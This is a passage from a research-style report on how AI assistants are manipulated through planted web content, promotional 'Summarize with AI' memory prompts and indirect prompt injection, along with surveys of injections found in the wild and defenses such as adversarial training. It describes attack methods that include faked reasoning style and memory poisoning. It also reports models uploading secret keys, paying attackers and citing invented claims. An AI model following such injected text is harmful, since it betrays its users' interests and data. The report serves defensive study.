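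Luo and Chen found nearly the opposite. They took ten saved search results for each of 225 products and replaced the main brand in the top three with an invented one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the invented brand in 49.8% of cases. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 13.3%, the lowest rate of the 12 models tested.

Several differences could explain this. Luo and Chen's pages were real pages with only the brand changed, so Claude had fewer signs of coordination to notice. Their models couldn't search again, and most of the questions and pages were in Chinese. Whatever the cause, doing well in one of these tests is poor evidence that a model is safe from planted claims in general.

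Suspicious models can also reject real products. Chen and colleagues asked models about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI agent, and gave the models unaltered search results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe in eight of ten cases, while GPT-5.4-mini never did. But when the researchers planted three pages about an invented add-on, GPT-5.4-mini gave the user the command to install it in all ten cases, while Claude refused each time.

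### An automatic search for persuasive text

A real promoter can keep rewriting a page until it works. Caville and colleagues automated this in SIREN, where a model edited the text and influenced Claude far more with plain claims than with instructions.

The study tested 23 kinds of edit, some in visible text and others in image descriptions or page metadata. The chosen business ranked first in 62 of 124 trials. That figure is somewhat high because 32 of the trials used only methods that had already done well. In the other 92 trials, which covered all 23 methods, the business ranked first 40 times. It never ranked first in 160 runs with the original pages.

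Successful edits usually kept working. When the researchers gave each winning page to the same model in ten new sessions, the business came first 93.6% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.3% on the stronger Sonnet 5. Text written for Haiku rarely worked on Sonnet. The researchers could test the reverse on only one question, where text written for Sonnet always worked on Haiku.

In the 46 trials that covered all methods on Sonnet, no first attempt succeeded, but 12 trials had succeeded by the twentieth attempt. A test with one fixed text, like that of Chen and colleagues, would not have revealed this weakness.

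In one run, the editing model was promoting a tour company that Sonnet had left out of its top three. General praise, hidden in link titles and image descriptions, got the company only an honorable mention. Sonnet's descriptions of rival companies cited review scores, so the editing model invented similar figures. The company rose to second place, but Sonnet attributed the figures to the company's own marketing. When the editing model repeated the claim across many links, the company dropped off the list. With fewer repetitions, it came first, and Sonnet stated the invented ranking as fact.

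SIREN supplies its pages through Anthropic's developer interface, so the results don't show whether a live search would find the edited page. But a promoter could test pages the same way before publishing them. Caville and colleagues reported the weakness to Anthropic but describe no fix. They allowed false claims throughout, so their results don't show how far a business could rise with only true claims.

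### A test on live browser assistants

All the success rates so far come from saved pages or simulated searches. Zendel and colleagues also tested four live products that can read a page open in the user's browser. They put a page of fake reviews on their own website and asked each assistant for a recommendation 20 times per attack.

| Assistant | Chose the attacker's company after safety reviews | Chose it after explicit instructions |
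|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | 100% | 20% |
| Brave's assistant | 100% | 100% |
| Perplexity's Comet | 60% | 0% |
| OpenAI's Codex browser | 20% | 0% |

Three of the four products resisted instructions better than false reviews. This suggests that their makers' work against prompt injection has had some effect but doesn't extend to persuasion. Twenty trials of one page are too few to give precise rates. The researchers also chose the page that the assistants read, so the attacker did not have to get it into search results.

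### Telling the model to be careful

Wen and colleagues tested whether a better prompt would protect shoppers. One version told the model not to treat commands in the sources as evidence. Another told it to balance claims across all the sources, so that no single page dominated. A third told it to list the evidence for and against each important claim before ranking anything. The table gives the share of cases in which the unsuitable product reached the top three.

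| Prompt | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Devstral Small 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added protection | 79.6% | 78.3% | 90.9% |
| Disregard commands in sources | 77.4% | 81.3% | 90.5% |
| Balance the sources | 68.1% | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Check the evidence before ranking | 49.9% | 39.1% | 73.2% |

Disregarding commands made almost no difference, as expected when only two of the eight kinds of rewritten page contained a command, and Qwen did slightly worse. Balancing the sources reduced promotion by 3 to 12 percentage points. Checking the evidence helped most, but the unsuitable product still appeared far more often than it did with a truthful page (3% to 13%).

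These models are fairly small, and a larger one might follow the prompts better. It would probably still need them, because the larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without added protection, put the unsuitable product in its top three in 72.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for the truthful page.

When Luo and Chen gave models a general warning to be skeptical, the closed commercial models recommended invented brands more often, by 24 percentage points on average. In a separate test on two open models, switching off step-by-step reasoning made them less likely to recommend the invented brand. Models that recommended it often justified their choice with community discussions that appeared nowhere in the altered pages.

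A narrower rule worked much better for Zendel and colleagues. When they told models to look for independent support before ruling out a company on safety grounds, the fake safety reviews' success rate fell from 68.4% to 3.6%. But the attacker in this test did not adapt to the rule. A real attacker could post the same fake hazard on several sites, and the results for Gemini 3 Flash show how persuasive apparent agreement can be.

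Requiring agreement can also hurt honest businesses that few people have written about. Luo and Chen tested two filters that accepted a recommendation only if it matched what models had learned in training or what several models agreed on. The filters blocked many of the invented brands but also removed 52% to 79% of legitimate recommendations.

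## "Summarize with AI" buttons: promotion stored in memory

A fake review can influence an answer only if the assistant finds it while working on that question. Some companies try to avoid this limit by adding instructions to the assistant's memory. In February 2026, Microsoft's Defender security team reported that businesses had used "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites to tell visitors' assistants to remember the site as a trusted source, as well as to summarize it. Microsoft calls this AI Recommendation Poisoning. It uses memory poisoning for advertising, whereas ZombieAgent used ChatGPT's memory to steal data.

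### From the click to a later answer

The button is a link that opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already entered. In Microsoft's example, the button accompanies an article on an invented website, ProductivityHub. The prompt contains a request for a summary of the article, followed by an instruction to remember ProductivityHub as the best source of productivity advice. Some assistants run such a prompt immediately, while others wait for the user to press Enter.

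The visitor can read the whole prompt by hovering over the button before clicking or by looking at the conversation afterwards, but someone who wanted a summary will probably read only that.

The assistant now has to store the instruction. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) explains that some assistants, including ChatGPT, let the model save a memory with a tool call. Other systems use a separate program that reads the conversation and selects what to keep. In Microsoft's screenshots, described in The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads*, the assistant saved an entry under "Interests" recording that it had summarized an article and that ProductivityHub was the user's preferred source for productivity advice.

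Weeks later, the user opens a new conversation and asks how to plan a busy week. Software adds the stored memories to the context along with the question. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of when stored memories do harm, writes this as

p = [M ‖ q]

where M is the set of memories, q is the new question and p is the combined text the model receives. Many products include every memory, whatever the question. The model therefore reads that the user prefers ProductivityHub and may recommend it, even if the user has forgotten the site. The entry might also affect what the assistant looks up. According to ZipTie's *How AI Remembers Your Content Across Sessions*, ChatGPT has used memories to personalize its web searches since April 2025.

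The model has little evidence that the entry is unreliable, because a pre-filled link sends its request as the user's own message. The assistant then turned a company's claim about itself into a statement about the user. The Decoder's description gives no indication that the entry recorded who wrote the request.

A user's genuine preference can look exactly like one planted by an injected instruction. A doctor might want an assistant to favor a certain medical journal, and the assistant should then do so. Microsoft's picture of Copilot's memory settings includes the sample entry "User thinks Microsoft is the best company", and nobody could tell from that sentence whether the user had ever said it.

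### What Microsoft counted

Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic for 60 days. It found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, law and software. The prompts were meant to plant promotional memories in Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Most of the prompts were instructions to remember the company's site as an authority or a source to cite, but the most aggressive were meant to store an entire sales pitch.

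Some accounts confused the number of prompts with the number of companies. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* refers to over 50 companies. Help Net Security's *That "summarize with AI" button might be manipulating you* (2026) gives the correct number, 31.

The number of websites with such buttons could be much higher, because a button that nobody sends by email would not appear in this traffic. The same prompt could also be on thousands of pages. Microsoft writes that every prompt contained a phrase such as "remember" or "as a trusted source". This may partly reflect how Microsoft searched, since its published queries look for those words.

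Microsoft counted attempts but gives no success rate. It doesn't report how many people clicked or how many assistants stored an entry, only that the effect varied between assistants and changed over time. It might have been able to count stored entries in Copilot, which it runs, but it gives no figure. Microsoft says it has added protections to Copilot and that several previously reported behaviors no longer work.

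Microsoft's examples of serious harm are hypothetical. In one, a finance chief commits millions to a cloud provider because of a button clicked weeks earlier. Microsoft also suggests that an assistant told to trust a site may trust the comments on it. A stranger could then benefit from that trust by posting there, much like the promoters who plant claims on Reddit.

### CiteMET and its successors

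The idea spread through people who sell marketing advice and software. Yesilyurt (2025) introduced it in June 2025, in *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack*, as a response to falling traffic from Google. He called it CiteMET, for "Cited, Memorable, Effective, Trackable". One suggestion was for shops to distribute the links before Black Friday, so that assistants would already remember the brand when customers asked them what to buy.

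Yesilyurt presents screenshots of traffic from ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity as results. He doesn't compare pages with and without the buttons, so the screenshots can't show that stored memories brought the visitors.

Site owners soon had ready-made tools. LLMrefs, which sells AI search tracking, lists its code package *citemet* as a way to "build brand presence in AI conversation memory". Ainauten's *AI Summary Widget* has a preset called "Cite & Remember". A site owner can use a preset like this to add the instruction without writing it, and some may not have thought about what it does to a visitor's account.

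The buttons can work without storing anything in an assistant's memory. Many of Yesilyurt's examples only ask an assistant to adapt a recipe or compare a product with its alternatives. One version of the listing for *Share to AI*, a WordPress plugin, says models will be more likely to memorize and cite the site, while another mentions only uses such as summaries and key points. Site owners can use the same software for either purpose, depending on the prompt they enter.

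Before Microsoft's report appeared, a Search Engine Journal writer had praised the recipe button but objected to links that add something to an AI assistant's memory without telling the user. Yesilyurt had described the method as nudging users, which the writer accepted only if the site disclosed what the click would do. That condition seems right, because a button labeled "Summarize this and remember our site" would be advertising that the visitor could refuse.

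### Do stored entries change answers?

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of the buttons. The writer at Search Engine Journal tried an account that had not clicked one, and ChatGPT did not cite the site. A single attempt is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the mechanism, in which a click changes only the memory of the account that clicked.

Giri's *AI Memory Poisoning in the Wild* reports an informal check made after Microsoft's report. ChatGPT, Grok and Mistral ran pre-filled prompts without a warning. Claude left the prompt in the text box and displayed a warning, while Google and Microsoft had removed the feature from Gemini and Copilot. Giri doesn't say how many trials were run. The page's instructions also tell visitors to send the prompt themselves, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that some assistants run it automatically. CoSnitch also got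 a pre-filled prompt to run automatically in Copilot.

LLMrefs' *How ChatGPT memory works, reverse engineered* argues that the buttons work because ChatGPT stores what users explicitly ask it to remember. LLMrefs has an interest in saying so, but the explanation is plausible.

Research on instructions hidden in documents provides better evidence. This route is harder for the attacker because the instruction is outside the user's message. Pulipaka and colleagues hid instructions in news articles, legal filings and other texts to make assistants store false memories about their users. They separately measured whether the assistant stored the memory, whether the memory system retrieved it in a new conversation, and whether the model then acted on it. The table shows their results for memories meant to change what the assistant says, when the model controls what it saves.

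| Model | Stored the memory | Retrieved it for a related question | Acted on it, related question | Acted on it, unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 92% | 54% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 91% | 69% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 90% | 83% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 95% | 85% | 6% |

The last two columns include only cases in which the model had received the memory. For GPT-5.5 and a related question, multiplying the three stages gives a rough chance of success for the whole attack:

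0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54 ≈ 0.50

The chance rises to about 54% for an assistant that puts every memory in the context, as the researchers say ChatGPT does, because there is no retrieval stage to fail. These rates are for injections whose wording another model had refined over many attempts. An older, simpler injection stored a memory on GPT-5.5 only 4.2% of the time. The researchers also tried some of their successful attacks on the live ChatGPT and Claude websites, where each assistant stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases.

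A planted memory about productivity advice would therefore probably have no effect when the user asks about cooking. That hardly matters to the company, which wants to be recommended only when someone asks about its subject.

A planted memory about how to answer can affect many more responses than a planted promotion. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested a news article with one added line that told AI assistants the user wanted very short answers without warnings. After summarizing the article, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved this as the user's preference every time. GPT-6 Luna saved a note about brevity in 13% of trials but never the part about warnings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 saved neither.

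Cahyono then asked Gemini unrelated questions about health, money and safety. Gemini left out at least one critical fact in 93% of its answers, compared with 21% when the article did not contain the planted line. For example, it told a user with an attached garage to run a generator under an eave or awning and did not mention carbon monoxide. A company selling risky investments would benefit from an assistant that leaves out warnings, though Cahyono was not studying advertising.

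The results for Luna and Haiku suggest that some newer models are good at ignoring text on a web page that is falsely presented as coming from the user. They don't show whether those models would ignore the same kind of text in the user's own message, where a button puts it.

### Compared with manipulating search results

A promoter who manipulates search results has to stay near the top, because the assistant searches again for each question. Once a company's promotion is stored in the assistant's memory of a user, the company no longer needs to rank for that user. In *CiteMET Method Part 2 AI Memory Optimization*, Yesilyurt distinguishes getting content discovered from getting it remembered.

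The disadvantage is that each click affects only one user. Yesilyurt admits that few visitors may click, and that a site still needs search traffic to bring people to the button. He compares the method to building an audience for later advertising. If 100,000 people visit a page and 1% click, the company can influence at most 1,000 assistants, whereas a high search ranking can affect everyone who asks about the subject. But those 1,000 people may keep asking about it for months or years.

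Memory poisoning is also harder for outsiders to notice and undo than search manipulation. A competitor can run a search and see that a dubious site ranks first, and the search engine can then demote it for everyone. But outsiders can't see what someone else's assistant has stored. If the company removes its button, the entries already planted remain until the users or the assistant's operator delete them.

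### Finding and deleting planted entries

Most assistants let users view and delete saved memories. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the list is in the personalization settings, where users can also turn the feature off. In 2024, OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* described a "Memory updated" notice that led to the full list. Such a notice helps if the user opens it, but it doesn't by itself show that the update came from a website's prompt.

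Microsoft advises people to hover over a button before clicking and to ask an assistant why it recommends something. Hovering doesn't reveal the prompt if the link has been shortened, and Yesilyurt suggests using link shorteners to track clicks. An assistant's explanation may also be unreliable, as Paeng found with Claude Opus 4.6.

Deleting the entry may not remove the preference. An assistant that also draws on past conversations, as Claude does, could pick it up again from the chat that the button started, so the user should delete that chat too. An agent can also make new copies of an instruction. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, planted instructions in five open-source memory systems and found all five vulnerable. An agent that followed a planted entry could save a record of its actions, which could carry the instruction into later sessions without the original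 entry.

Organizations can find the links with queries that Microsoft published for its Defender products. These search emails, Teams messages and recorded clicks for links to assistants with words such as "remember", "trusted" or "citation" in the prompt. The email query would miss two links in Yesilyurt's original article because its list of domains doesn't include X's website, which one link uses to open Grok, or google.com, which the other uses to open Google's AI Mode. *Share to AI* also allows prompts in other languages, many of which the query would miss because its keywords are in English.

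Clicking a button on an ordinary web page leaves no trace in email or Teams, so an organization also needs its web proxy logs or browser histories to find those clicks. Defender's raw data goes back only 30 days, but a planted memory entry can last much longer. A match shows at most that somebody clicked, so someone still has to check the assistant's memory to find out whether it stored anything.

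### Asking before writing to memory

Defenses built for documents would probably do little against the buttons. Pulipaka and colleagues reduced GPT-5.5's storage of false memories from 99.8% to 1.8% by marking outside text as untrusted and telling the model not to form memories from it. A button's prompt arrives as the user's message, so it would not be marked as untrusted. They also confirmed that models given stricter instructions still saved what users directly asked them to save. An assistant has to do this to be useful, but it would then also save what the button's prompt asks it to save.

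If the assistant had to ask before saving to memory, the visitor to ProductivityHub would get a summary and then a question about making the site their preferred source. Many visitors would refuse because they hadn't asked for that. The company would have to persuade them openly, which is the disclosure Search Engine Journal wanted. The question would have to show the exact text to be saved and that the request came from a link.

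Asking users to approve every saved memory would annoy people who use memory a lot. The operator could instead ask only in conversations that began with a pre-filled link or in which the assistant has read outside text. The rule would have to cover the whole conversation, because an injected instruction can stay inactive until the user's next message, as happened in the calendar attacks on Gemini.

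Some harmful entries would still look acceptable. When Cahyono's test user asked for a two-line summary, GLM-5.3 Flash saved a preference for brevity in 45% of trials even without the planted line. A user asked to approve "prefers short answers" might reasonably agree. People also approve memories in bulk. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) found that a routine request to save everything important could move manipulated content that the user had never asked to keep into an agent's long-term memory.

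Developers can also limit how a stored preference affects an answer. Cahyono had models list the essential points before they saw the user's profile, then write the answer using the profile. In four of five models, this restored more of the missing information than a simple instruction did, though the test used preferences presented as the user's own, not planted ones. A shopping assistant could first rank products without the profile, then tell the user if a stored preference changed the ranking. A user who really prefers a certain source would still get it, and one who had only clicked a button would learn about the stored entry.

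## What injected instructions on the public web ask for

Microsoft counted memory prompts in links that people sent by email. In April 2026, two research teams reported on instructions they had found in web pages. Few were meant to steal anything, and only a minority were meant to advertise. Most were meant to confuse, turn away or expose bots that copy websites.

### Searching 1.2 billion addresses

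Khodayari and colleagues worked mainly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They processed 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, about half of the archive's October 2025 edition. A host is the server name in a web address, such as www.example.com, and roughly corresponds to one website.

Having a language model read every page would have cost too much, so the researchers searched for phrases instead. They collected known injection wordings from research papers and industry reports, then swapped in synonyms, such as "forget" for "ignore" or "commands" for "instructions". Their software checked each page for all 3,963 resulting phrases in a single pass.

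A page containing such a phrase may only be a tutorial or a news story about prompt injection. Two reviewers therefore grouped matches with the same wording and position, and checked whether the text was addressed to a model or only discussed. They accepted every match in an HTTP header (a line of technical information that a server sends before the page), because such phrases have no ordinary use there. They confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches in Common Crawl. The confirmed matches were on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. They then searched Censys and Shodan, which scan internet-connected machines, and this raised the total to 15,387 instances on 2,042 hosts.

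Only the Common Crawl figures can show how common injections are, because every result the team took from the other two services already contained the phrases. In Common Crawl, about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000 contain an injection.

Both rates are minimums, because the search would miss most injections in other languages and any that avoid the familiar commands. Unit 42 describes web pages that put invisible characters between letters, replace Latin letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones, or assemble the instruction with a script after the page has loaded. A fake review contains no command for the search to match. The choice of phrases also affects the results. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections tell the model to abandon its current task, but many of the phrases they searched for mean just that.

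### Six kinds of aim

| Aim | Instances | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the reader | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers, or repeat a word endlessly |
| Protect data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this page or reuse personal details |
| Identify bots | 3,096 | 245 | Include a certain phrase in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop earlier instructions and do something else |
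| Manipulate reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Recommend, praise or cite this page |
| Obtain data | 13 | 10 | Reveal the operator's instructions or a secret key |

The instances add up to more than 15,387 because one instruction can have several aims. For example, one tells the model to return random numbers and adds that anyone who trains on the site gives up their own intellectual property.

Nearly all the disruptive instructions ask for useless output. Only 157 contain commands that could do damage if an agent ran them, such as deleting files or database tables.

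In the reputation category, 1,040 instances promote content or a product, 542 demand citation, 502 ask for a positive review and 48 promote a job candidate. These groups also overlap. For example, an instruction hidden in a job application tells the screening software to give this candidate full marks and deduct points from everyone else.

### One template on one host

The 542 demands for citation come from only two hosts, so they are weak evidence of a common practice. One template on one host accounts for 541 of them. Someone probably added the text to a site-wide page design, and the survey counted it again on each page.

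Counting hosts instead of instances can reverse the order. There are fewer requests for positive reviews than demands for citation, but the review requests are on more hosts (85), so many more people seem to have tried them. The 1,040 promotional instances are on 35 hosts, which is few given how well promotion has worked in experiments, though this search would have missed promotional text without a command.

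The number of hosts can also overstate or understate how many people write injections. One template, which tells the model to return a fixed string indefinitely, appears on 1,018 hosts, half of those in the dataset, and almost always once per host. A header called X-LLM appears on 1,017 hosts. The close match suggests that somebody configured about a thousand servers the same way, so a single operator could account for much of the apparent breadth. On job boards and marketplaces, many independent people post under one host. They wrote 2,124 of the Common Crawl instances on 25 hosts, and for those sites the number of pages is a better guide to how many people were involved.

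Site operators were responsible for about 81% of the instances in Common Crawl. Comments and forum posts made up less than 2%, so only a small share of the instances in this survey were commands that strangers planted on other people's websites.

### Site owners against bots

Website owners have long used a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone, but a crawler can ignore it. Some owners try other methods, partly because they get so many unwanted visits. Digiday's *Media Briefing* reports that the publisher People Inc. blocks tens of millions of requests from AI crawlers, and that one account tried to open about a million *Financial Times* articles in eight hours.

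The mildest countermeasure is a test to detect AI. For example, an employer might add a line to a job advertisement telling any AI that writes an application to begin with a particular phrase. Human applicants can ignore the line, so the phrase shows that a bot wrote the application. Khodayari and colleagues found 2,499 instructions of this general kind on job sites, forums and sign-up pages. Another 598 were traps that tell the model to do something revealing, such as request a web address that includes the model's name. The same method leaked mail from ChatGPT and names from Claude, but here it collects much less private information.

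Instructions to output nonsense are harder to justify as a defense. A crawler that only saves pages for later training has no model following instructions, so the command probably has no effect during collection. The nonsense is more likely to reach someone who asked an assistant to summarize the page. The model also can't tell a legitimate owner's command from an attacker's, since both would override the user's request. Training a model to ignore one will probably make it ignore the other.

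Site owners may soon have less need for such commands, at least against training. According to Engadget's *Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls*, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have agreed to honor a shared robots.txt rule that opts a site out of AI training. Anthropic already honors it, and Microsoft plans to start on February 1, 2027. The rule won't undo past copying, stop other kinds of crawling, or affect companies that ignore it.

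### Where the text is hidden

About half of the instances (7,887) were in HTTP headers, which browsers use for things like caching and redirects and don't display on the page. Site owners can also define their own headers, and most of the injected ones were named X-AI. Another 1,996 instances were in structured data, the machine-readable descriptions that websites provide for search engines. There were 675 in code comments and 221 in page titles and other metadata.

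The remaining 4,608 were in ordinary page elements, where a visitor might have seen them. When the researchers loaded those pages in a browser in January 2026, 1,583 of the instructions were gone and 86 could not be checked. Of the 2,939 still there, only 236 (8%) were visible. Website owners had hidden the rest by matching the text to the background, covering it, shrinking it or placing it outside the visible area.

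Many injections stay online for a long time. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year before the survey, 66% already contained an injection.

*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) is a newer scan that looked only at headers. In a sample of 217 million web responses, it found 7,959 sites that send headers aimed at AI agents, but only 30 injection attempts. This fits the earlier survey better than it seems to, because that survey found injected headers from at most 179 hosts in a Common Crawl sample more than five times as large. ilsoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI* describes some of Andrews' examples. One header told the model to answer "meow". Another, on a research site set up to test agents, posed as a security check and told the agent to run a command that would have downloaded a legitimate scanning tool.

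Andrews' company, Signals Corps, also examined llms.txt, a file in which site owners can address AI systems openly, and found two injection attempts among 113,457 sites.

### What happens when a model reads them

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether these instructions work. They chose 100 different injections, gave each page to 13 models in four formats, and asked for a summary. People checked all 5,200 answers.

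| Format | Followed the injection | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the displayed page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The three smallest models followed 8% of the injections in plain text, while other groups of models followed between 2.4% and 3.4%. A model reading HTML can see that a sentence is inside a comment or an invisible box, but after conversion to plain text, the same sentence looks like part of the article.

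The rates for HTML and full responses are low partly because some pages were too long for the model and those trials failed. Without the failed trials, the rates rise only to about 1.4% and 0.3%. Snapshots had few failures and still had a much lower rate than plain text, so structure does seem to help. Converting a page to plain text normally discards headers and comments, so an injection placed there would never have reached the model. The rate for injections the model did read could therefore be higher than 3.9%.

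In six trials, the model identified the malicious instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

A summary can show that a model has adopted the attacker's task, but not what an agent with tools would do next. A model that can only write a paragraph can't make a payment, delete a folder or search private mail. It also has no second step at which it might stop and reconsider. The rate for agents could therefore be higher or lower.

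SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes a live website for a supposed Python library, filled with search terms to attract programmers. Its off-screen text contained instructions for AI agents to pay a small license fee in cryptocurrency, along with the code to do so. The security company Zscaler tested 26 models in a sandboxed agent with web browsing and payment tools. Four of them paid, including Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

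The rate of four out of 26 (15%) isn't comparable with the 3.9% for plain text, because Zscaler chose one carefully written page, while the survey's sample included many jokes and protests. The result still shows that an ordinary pretext on a real website can make some models spend money. The attacker's wallet had received payments, but none matched the amount on the website, so there is no sign that the page had tricked anyone's agent into paying.

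### Google's study

Google also searched Common Crawl, whose monthly editions contain two to three billion pages. Its researchers looked for common injection phrases, used Gemini to assess whether the text was out of place on the page, and checked the results by hand. They found much the same mixture of pranks, promotion and attempts to turn bots away. One site tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. Google also describes a harmless use, where a site's author asks AI tools to include relevant context in their summaries.

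Google found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to delete the files on a user's machine. It considers the deletion commands unlikely to work. Most of these seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual website owners. Google saw no significant use of the data-theft prompts that security researchers published in 2025.

Google found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It doesn't give the counts, so the increase could be a small number of pages, and its study can't confirm the rate that Khodayari and colleagues calculated. Both studies use Common Crawl, which leaves out most social media.

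The security company Forcepoint, reporting in the same week, gave more weight to the malicious cases. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes ten that Forcepoint found on live websites, including complete instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal and a crude request for a secret API key. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and suspects that people are sharing tools.

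### Why so little data theft turns up

Thirteen of 15,387 instances of injected instructions asked for data, and nine of those asked only for the system prompt (the operator's instructions to the model). Yet researchers have repeatedly taken emails, files and chat histories from commercial assistants.

Much of the difference comes from where people looked. ShadowLeak, EchoLeak and Miggo's attack on Gemini began with an email or a calendar invitation, which would never be in Common Crawl. Many of the programs that read public pages are crawlers with no private data to leak.

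A web survey also misses injected instructions in other channels. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes scripts for disguising internet traffic that were uploaded to its hosting service. They contained thousands of lines assuring AI code reviewers that the program was harmless.

The surveys would also miss some of the best attacks that do use web pages. Paul's fake coffee shop showed its login page only to Claude, so Common Crawl's crawler would have saved a website that looked harmless. An archive is more likely to include a page that stays up for a year than one that a criminal takes down after a few days.

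Still, thieves may not have much reason to use injections yet. Google points out that injections used to be difficult and that hijacked assistants often failed to carry out the task. A criminal needs the page to reach an assistant with the whole lethal trifecta, and the assistant's maker may at any time block the channel that sends data out. A researcher only has to succeed once, often on their own account, and has good reason to choose the most alarming result. Google expects attacks to become more common as assistants improve and criminals automate their own work. By August 2026, criminals had begun developing tools for injecting instructions into AI agents, according to Underhill (2026) in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*.

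## Defenses: training the model, filtering its input and limiting its tools

Most of the fixes so far closed one route by which data left an assistant, but the model still read and sometimes followed injected text. Developers can also defend assistants more generally by training the model to ignore injected instructions, filtering those instructions out, or limiting what the assistant can do if it follows them.

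### Why models obey text from the wrong source

Model makers label tool results as data and train models not to follow instructions in them. To find out why this often fails, Ye and colleagues measured how a model represents the source of a text while processing it.

A model converts each token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The researchers took passages of ordinary web text and gave each one five labels in turn: system, user, tool, the model's reasoning and the model's answer. They then trained a simple classifier to work out the label from the hidden state. The passages were the same under every label, so the classifier could learn only what the label changed. For a token with hidden state hₜ, it estimates

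P(user | hₜ)

which is the probability that the model represents the token as the user's words.

Next they labeled real user messages as tool results. This probability stayed between 76% and 88% in the four open models they tested, although it should have dropped to about zero if the label decided the matter. The model takes text that sounds like a user to be from the user, whatever its label.

One experiment tested agents that could run commands on a computer holding a file of secret keys. The agent had to summarize a web page that contained an instruction to upload the file. Most models uploaded it in 0% to 2% of attempts, but one small model did so in 26%. When the page also imitated the style of the model's own reasoning, every model uploaded the file in 56% to 70% of attempts.

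A related test in ordinary chats suggests that the style mattered more than the argument. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones. Removing the style but keeping the argument reduced the success rate from 61% to 10%.

In a further 1,000 injection attempts on an agent, the researchers kept the command the same and varied the text around it. They grouped the attempts by how strongly the model represented the command as the user's words. The command succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest group and 70% in the highest. This is good evidence that confusion about roles helps injections succeed. However, the researchers could examine the internals of only open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so the largest commercial models may differ.

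Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can resist an injection. It can recognize that the text came from a tool, which should work against any wording, or it can recognize a familiar kind of attack. They argue that current models mostly do the second, which means attacks with new wording can get through. A model that has learned to treat uploads as a sign of attack may also refuse an upload its user asks for.

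### Training against an automated attacker

OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, a model that writes prompt injections. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), GPT-Red tries an attack, observes the response and revises the attack. GPT-Red and the defending models are trained together. GPT-Red is rewarded when an attack works, and a defender is rewarded when it resists the attack and still finishes the user's task. Without the task requirement, a defender could be rewarded for refusing everything.

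Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios on a copy of a public test of indirect injections, far more than human testers did. GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent, cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and canceling another customer's order.

An early version of GPT-Red found an attack that OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought". The name suggests that it is similar to the imitation of reasoning that Ye and colleagues used. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been trained against GPT-Red. The newer model may have become better at telling who is speaking, or it may have learned to spot this particular attack, and the large improvement is consistent with either.

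OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections and scores above 97% on several tests of indirect ones. It also had one-sixth as many failures as GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection. But on a test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 20.0% of cases against GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% against GPT-5.5. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, reported those figures but did not write the test. One likely reason for the difference between the tests is that OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-Red but not against Gray Swan's attacks.

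*The Framing Gap* (August 2026) found a similar weakness in SecAlign, a published training defense. SecAlign places untrusted text in a separate input and trains the model to prefer answers that ignore commands there. It stopped a blunt command that had worked on the untrained model in all 20 trials. But 32.5% of reworded attacks on an agent with tools still succeeded.

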